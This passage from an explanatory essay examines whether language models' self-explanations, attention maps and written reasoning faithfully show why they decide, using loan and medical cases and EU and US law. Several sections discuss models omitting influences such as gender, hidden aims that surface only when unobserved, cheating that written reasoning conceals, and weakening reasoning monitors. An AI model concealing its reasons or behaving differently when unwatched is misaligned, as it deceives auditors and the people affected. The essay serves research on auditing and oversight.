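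It is encouraging that larger models did better, but in these tasks a sensible reason is usually the real one, so a better model may simply be better at giving sensible reasons. The researchers warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly conceal reasons that people would disapprove of.

### Editing the input as the explanation suggests

Researchers can also test an explanation by making the change it specifies. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, describe a case in which Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a senior software job. They asked it for an edit to the CV, in five words or fewer, that would change its answer to yes. It replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. It then accepted the edited CV in a new conversation, so the explanation passed the test. In the same conversation, the request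 for a yes could have influenced the second answer.

They also had models list the words that decided an answer, or black them out. These explanations passed if the model could no longer answer once those words were removed. No type of explanation was reliable across models and tasks. For classifying film reviews, edits were the most faithful type for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were faithful only on film reviews, and its word lists only on two other tasks. All these models date from 2023, so the variation matters more than the particular pattern.

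If a model passes, the edited CV shows that a computer science degree was enough for a yes, but ten more years of experience might have been enough too. Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could pass without any knowledge of itself. If it judges CVs much as people do and edits them much as people would, its edits will match its judgements.

### Comparing claimed and measured influence

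People usually give reasons such as "her experience", which single words capture only crudely, so Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

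To measure this across a dataset, a second language model lists the concepts in each question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. A concept's measured influence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the first model's answers before and after the change. Its claimed influence is the share of explanations that cite it. Faithfulness is the correlation between measured and claimed influence across concepts.

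On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty is large enough that the order could easily be different. On 30 medical exam questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. In one medical question, about a cheerleader who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, but Claude never mentioned it. Claude always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

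The method also revealed a kind of omission that earlier work had missed. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. The models nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. Removing the mention of wealth left the question at least as ambiguous, but both GPT models then often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the cautious answer, perhaps because of safety training, and the explanations left out its influence.

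A single score hides such differences. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the bias questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's and this kind of caution less often. In the main experiments, the models wrote their explanations before answering, so the scores are evidence about written reasoning as well as explanations given on request.

### Is a consistent explanation a faithful one?

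Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. An explanation must be consistent with the model's behaviour to be faithful, but consistency isn't enough, because the model could produce the answer and the explanation through quite different internal processes. When they ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely from test to test.

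Their own measure is a slightly more direct comparison of how the model produces its answer and its explanation. It estimates how much each input word contributed to each of them, then checks whether the two sets of contributions match. It makes these estimates by hiding different combinations of words and averaging the effect of adding each word back. They accept that this measure, too, captures only consistency.

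The objection holds when an explanation passes the test, but it matters less when one fails. Swapping the nursing candidates' genders shows that gender affected the choice, whatever happened inside the model, so an explanation that omits gender is at best seriously incomplete. A pass can also be useful. If a model predicts that it would accept an applicant with a different degree, and it does, the applicant has learned something true about the system. But a pass can't establish that the model will describe its own behavior correctly in untested cases.

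A model's explanation of its own arithmetic can be consistent but false. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit methods to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises what they found when the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second finds that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

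No test that only changes the input could reveal this error, because both methods give the same answer to every sum that the model gets right. If 59 becomes 58, for example, both give 94. The researchers had to look inside the model, as Parcalabescu and Frank recommend. Their tools capture only part of the computation, even for short prompts, so they could in principle have missed a carrying step. But the parallel paths they found differ from the method the model described. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way to add.

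### Does a model have access to its own processing?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model can't explain its own decision when asked. Asking why it gave an answer runs the model again, and the second run predicts likely text as the first one did. An explanation of the mechanism would have to reflect the training data, the parameters or the internal activity behind the answer, and the model's text can't do this if the model can't draw on them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

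The addition example fits this view, but the view depends on a condition that may not hold. When a transformer explains an answer in the same conversation, its attention heads can draw on vectors that it computed while reading the question and writing the answer. Those vectors may contain traces of how it reached the answer. Experiments on whether the model can turn those traces into an accurate report have had mixed results so far.

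*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, so the first model seemed to have information about itself that its behaviour didn't reveal. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

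The evidence on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, also proved weak. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Song's group found that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. Any reader can guess from a strange sentence that the temperature was high, so the model didn't need access to its settings.

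Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly by adding the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activity and asking the model whether it noticed anything. Because he had chosen the concept, he knew what a correct report would be. Models sometimes noticed and named it, although one summary of the paper gives a success rate of only about 20% for the strongest model. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also report moderate detection rates, with no false alarms, and trace the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

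Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. They found that the models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and that the models often made one up. A model like this might correctly report that something had influenced its decision but name the wrong influence.

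Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) may explain why self-reports are accurate only in some cases. The researchers identified a small set of internal patterns in Claude, which they call the J-space, each linked to a word the model is disposed to say. The J-space can hold only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" appeared before Claude answered. Replacing that pattern with the one for "rugby" made Claude report that it had been thinking of rugby, so the report depended on the internal state.

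In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude said the language was French when asked to name it, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Its report and its writing evidently drew on different internal information about the passage's language.

When the researchers removed the most active J-space patterns, Claude could no longer do multi-step reasoning, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Most tests of self-explanations use tasks like these last two. A model may therefore be able to report an intermediate step in a long problem fairly accurately, but have little to report about why it called a review negative. This is an inference from one company's study of its own models, and nobody has yet tested it by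 scoring a model's explanations on both kinds of task.

### Can training make self-explanations more faithful?

Researchers have no collection of true explanations to train a model on, but they can measure which words matter to its answers. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) hid one word at a time (leave-one-out importance) to find the word that mattered most to each answer. For "I hate waking up early", this might be "hate". They then trained the model to name that word, to black it out, or to replace it with one that would reverse the answer, such as "love".

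The table shows how often explanations from their larger model, with 13 billion parameters, passed Madsen and colleagues' tests before and after training.

| Explanation | Sentiment of tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Black it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replace it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

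The rates are low partly because one word rarely decides an answer. Even the words the researchers had identified as most influential changed the answer for only 30.4% of the tweets, so the trained model's 25.5% is not far below the limit.

Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. After learning to name words in tweets, the model also did better at naming them in sentence pairs (by 7.2 percentage points) and news stories (by 4.4 points). Training on one type of explanation often helped with the others. But the model didn't reliably get better at blacking out or replacing words on new tasks, and when explanations could include several words, only naming improved consistently.

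The test favours this training, because both are based on what happens when a word is removed. It's also unclear whether the model learned to consult its own processing or just which words usually matter. It named words such as "hate" for tweets and "Iraq" for news, which Doi and colleagues take as a sign that it wasn't following one fixed rule, but an outside observer would probably name the same words. A better check would be to train a different model on the same data and see whether it explains the first model's answers equally well. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), a study of models trained to report simple internal signals, proposes this kind of comparison and says its own results don't settle whether models have privileged access before such training.

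Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their internal features and the causal structure of their computations. They found that models could explain their own internals better than other models could, and concluded that models have privileged access to them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own vectors, while another model must first learn to interpret them. That is a good reason not to call the ability introspection in the human sense. The objection matters less to an auditor, who mainly needs accurate descriptions and can check them by intervening on the features they mention.

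### What use is an explanation that may be wrong?

Sarkar doesn't want models to stop producing these texts. He thinks that people usually need help deciding whether an output is right and what to do if it isn't, and that an account of the mechanism may only confuse them. For example, someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what it does. Arguments for and against an answer can also prompt people to think about it more carefully, even if those arguments had nothing to do with how the model produced it.

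He worries that people will mistake such arguments for evidence. He cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. The reply was a false statement about the world more than about the model's own reasoning, but it shows how easily people trust a system's statements about its own output.

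Sarkar proposes that a model asked to explain an answer should state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer, labelled as arguments. The disclaimer is too sweeping if models can report some of their intermediate steps, but it is a safer default than a confident explanation. The label matters more when the user can't easily check the explanation. A user can check an explanation of a formula by trying the formula, however the model came to write it, but a rejected job applicant can't check the reasons they receive unless someone runs the model again on a changed application.

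## Can these explanations support transparency claims?

A transparency claim is a statement to users, auditors, courts or regulators that some material shows why a system acted as it did. For example, a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications might present an attention map, a chain of thought or a self-explanation to show why the model refused someone. Whether the material supports the claim depends on what the bank asserts, because some assertions need far more evidence than others.

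### What evidence does each claim need?

The most modest claim is that certain inputs mattered to an output. A developer can test this by changing or deleting those inputs and running the model again, as long as the altered text still resembles the model's training data. The developer can use an attention map to choose which inputs to test first.

People who are turned down usually want to know why they didn't get a better result. Knowing what the model generally relies on doesn't answer that. Income might have the most influence across all loan applications, but an applicant with a high income was probably turned down for some other reason. The evidence has to show which differences in that person's own file would have changed the result.

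A claim that a model didn't use a forbidden factor, such as gender, is the hardest to support with an attention map or a reasoning text. Either one can show some of the factors behind a decision, but the claim depends on knowing all of them. Pruthi and colleagues altered models so that they used gender words while barely attending to them, and warned that a dishonest developer could mislead regulators with attention maps from such models. Written reasoning has also often left out influences that changed a model's answer.

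A better test is to change the factor and check whether the decisions change. The bank has to change every sign of gender, including indirect ones such as a women's college or a period of maternity leave. It also has to test enough files. If no decision changes in 300 randomly chosen files, the true rate of changed decisions could still be about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no changes in 300 files about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a bank with 100,000 applicants a year, that would be 1,000 people. The bank can therefore report an upper limit for the kinds of change it tested, but not that the rate is zero.

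A claim that a system has no hidden aim is even broader, because it covers situations that nobody has tested. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no oversight would pass every test it detects. Realistic tests, monitoring during use and studies of the model's internal activity can all provide evidence against a hidden aim, but they can't rule one out.

### What does the law require?

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

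Neither article mentions faithfulness. Article 86 still seems to require some accuracy, because an invented account of a decision presumably doesn't explain the decision's main elements. Courts have had little time to settle how much accuracy it requires.

Neither article has much practical force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed Article 13. That article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment among the sensitive uses.

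The amendment left Article 86 on the Act's general timetable, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply to the listed uses until December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out. A bank could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design later changes significantly. A credit model that a bank installs in 2026 and never significantly changes might stay outside the Act indefinitely, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

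The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In case C-203/22, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company responsible for the assessment must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied".

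The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness, since a convincing description of some other procedure would not satisfy them. According to datenschutz-notizen, a German website on data protection, the ruling also means that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The information must cover the individual case, including the possible effects of different data. An attention map would probably fall short, because it is more like part of the formula than an account of what different data would have changed.

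American credit law is more explicit about accuracy. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons, and it can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

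Even accurate reasons depend on a comparison. For scoring systems that give points for each factor, the commentary allows comparing the applicant either with people who just passed or with all applicants, and the two methods can put different reasons first. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for time in their job. People who just passed average 25 and 18, so the larger shortfall is in job time (8 points, compared with 5 for income). All applicants average 35 and 20, so by that method the larger shortfall is in income (15 points, compared with 10 for job time).

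### A refused loan

A language model doesn't give separate points for each factor, so a lender has to find the reasons for a decision another way. Suppose a model reads and scores loan applications, and the lender approves those with at least 0.50. One applicant scores 0.44. Her file gives her first name and postcode, and mentions two overdrafts, eight months in her current job and an earlier period of maternity leave.

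The attention map, averaged over the heads in the last layer, is darkest on "overdrafts". This shows that those heads gave their largest average weight to the vector at that position, but not that the overdrafts lowered the score or that the other details didn't.

When asked for its reasons, the model's reply lists the overdrafts and the short time in the job. A model could generate this reply without any access to its own processing, because both are sensible reasons for a refusal. The bank can treat them as two hypotheses to test.

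The bank then changes the file and runs the model again:

| Change to the file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | Refused |
| No overdrafts | 0.47 | Refused |
| Three years in the job | 0.53 | Approved |
| A postcode in a richer district | 0.52 | Approved |
| A man's first name | 0.44 | Refused |
| A man's first name, and "career break" for "maternity leave" | 0.51 | Approved |

Removing the overdrafts alone would not have changed the decision, although they come first on the attention map. More time in the job would have changed it, so the self-explanation was partly right, but it left out the postcode. Someone who tested only the first name would have concluded that gender played no part. The last row shows that the wording about maternity leave mattered, at least in combination with the name. To separate the two effects, the bank should also try "career break" with the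 original name.

These results are good evidence of why this applicant got this outcome, and the kind of information the ruling on Dun & Bradstreet calls for. They don't show how the model came to penalise the postcode, or how it treats other applicants. They also depend on which changes the bank chose to test, since one year in the job might not have been enough to change the outcome. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the tests show what the model would have recommended, which may differ from what the officer would have decided.

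### Attention maps in medicine

Attention maps are common in research on clinical predictions, so doctors are among the people most likely to encounter them. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), a survey with experiments in healthcare and driving, still credits self-attention with helping to identify the "salience of participating words".

Attention works better as an explanation in some medical uses than it does for text. Software for analysing tissue slides often cuts the image into thousands of patches, encodes each patch separately and combines them with one attention layer. Each weight therefore belongs to one visible piece of tissue, and a pathologist can check whether a highlighted patch contains a tumour.

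Such a map can support a claim about where to look, but it gives much weaker support to a claim that the model ignored something. Suppose ten patches have weights of 0.05 each and 5,000 others have weights of 0.0001 each. The ten would stand out and the rest would look blank, but each group has half the total weight. If the hospital's scanner gives every patch a slight tint, the tint could influence the diagnosis without any patch standing out. Scanning the same slides on another machine would test for this.

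### Reasoning text in system cards

AI developers publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. In these, they use the model's written reasoning mainly as evidence about misbehaviour and hidden aims. In 2026, developers reported that this evidence was getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

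After a decline like this, a clean chain of thought provides less reassurance. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of 100 tasks and its reasoning reveals the cheating in 8 of them. Of the 92 tasks with clean reasoning, 2 involve cheating, or about 2%. If a newer model cheats as often but reveals it only 4 times, 6 of the 96 clean cases involve cheating, or about 6%. A reader can't tell the two models apart from the clean reasoning alone. A system card that cites clean reasoning should therefore also report how often the model's reasoning reveals known misbehaviour.

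That rate is hard to measure outside planned tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the typical monitoring arrangement as one AI agent reviewing another's actions and reasoning text. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

Users of several products, including ChatGPT, see a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. The summary may misrepresent the reasoning, which may itself misrepresent the computation. For example, if the reasoning mentions some influence 80% of the time and the summary keeps 70% of those mentions, users learn of the influence only 56% of the time. A summary could also make disorganised reasoning look orderly. Outside researchers who see only summaries can't tell whether missing information was left out of the reasoning or the summary, so they can't fully check a developer's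 claims about the original text.

### Turning internal activity into text

If models write down less of their reasoning, developers can try to read it from their hidden states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model for this. One receives a hidden state h and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state, producing ĥ. Training minimises the average of

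‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers divide this error by the average squared distance of hidden states from their mean, and subtract the result from 1. The resulting score is 0 for always guessing the mean and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions preserved much but not all of the information.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised large departures from that starting point.

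The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference between them to the model's own hidden state. When the added change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though this worked only about half the time.

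The method also helped in a real audit. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages. Finding this data is much stronger evidence than the descriptions alone.

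The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might include a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

The finding most relevant to claims about hidden aims is that the descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude believed it was being tested when it hadn't written so. Nobody can check such a belief directly, but these indications were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected something real.

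The descriptions can also reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender. In the bank's case, a mention of gender would be good evidence that the model had this information, but it wouldn't show that the decision depended on it. Finding no mention would show even less, because the descriptions leave out part of each hidden state.

Models may come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey argues that this risk makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

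### Is an imperfect explanation better than none?

The case for using imperfect explanations is strongest when they lead to further checks. A description of hidden states led Anthropic's researchers to faulty data that they might not otherwise have looked for. An applicant who receives a wrong reason can at least dispute it, which is harder to do when no reason is given. A monitor that catches 70% of serious misbehaviour is worth running, provided that nobody removes other safeguards because of it.

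The argument against using these explanations to support transparency claims is that people may stop checking. Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. A plausible explanation can increase this trust whether or not it is faithful, so increased trust is not evidence that the explanation is accurate. If regulators accepted attention maps as proof that a model ignores gender, developers would also have a reason to train models whose maps show little attention to gendered words, and less reason to pay for tests that might reveal a problem.

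The harm a misleading attention map does also depends on how it is used. It wastes some time or delays a discovery for an auditor who uses it to choose which words to test. But if the bank uses the same map to certify that gender played no part, the applicant may have no reason to ask for the test that would have shown otherwise.
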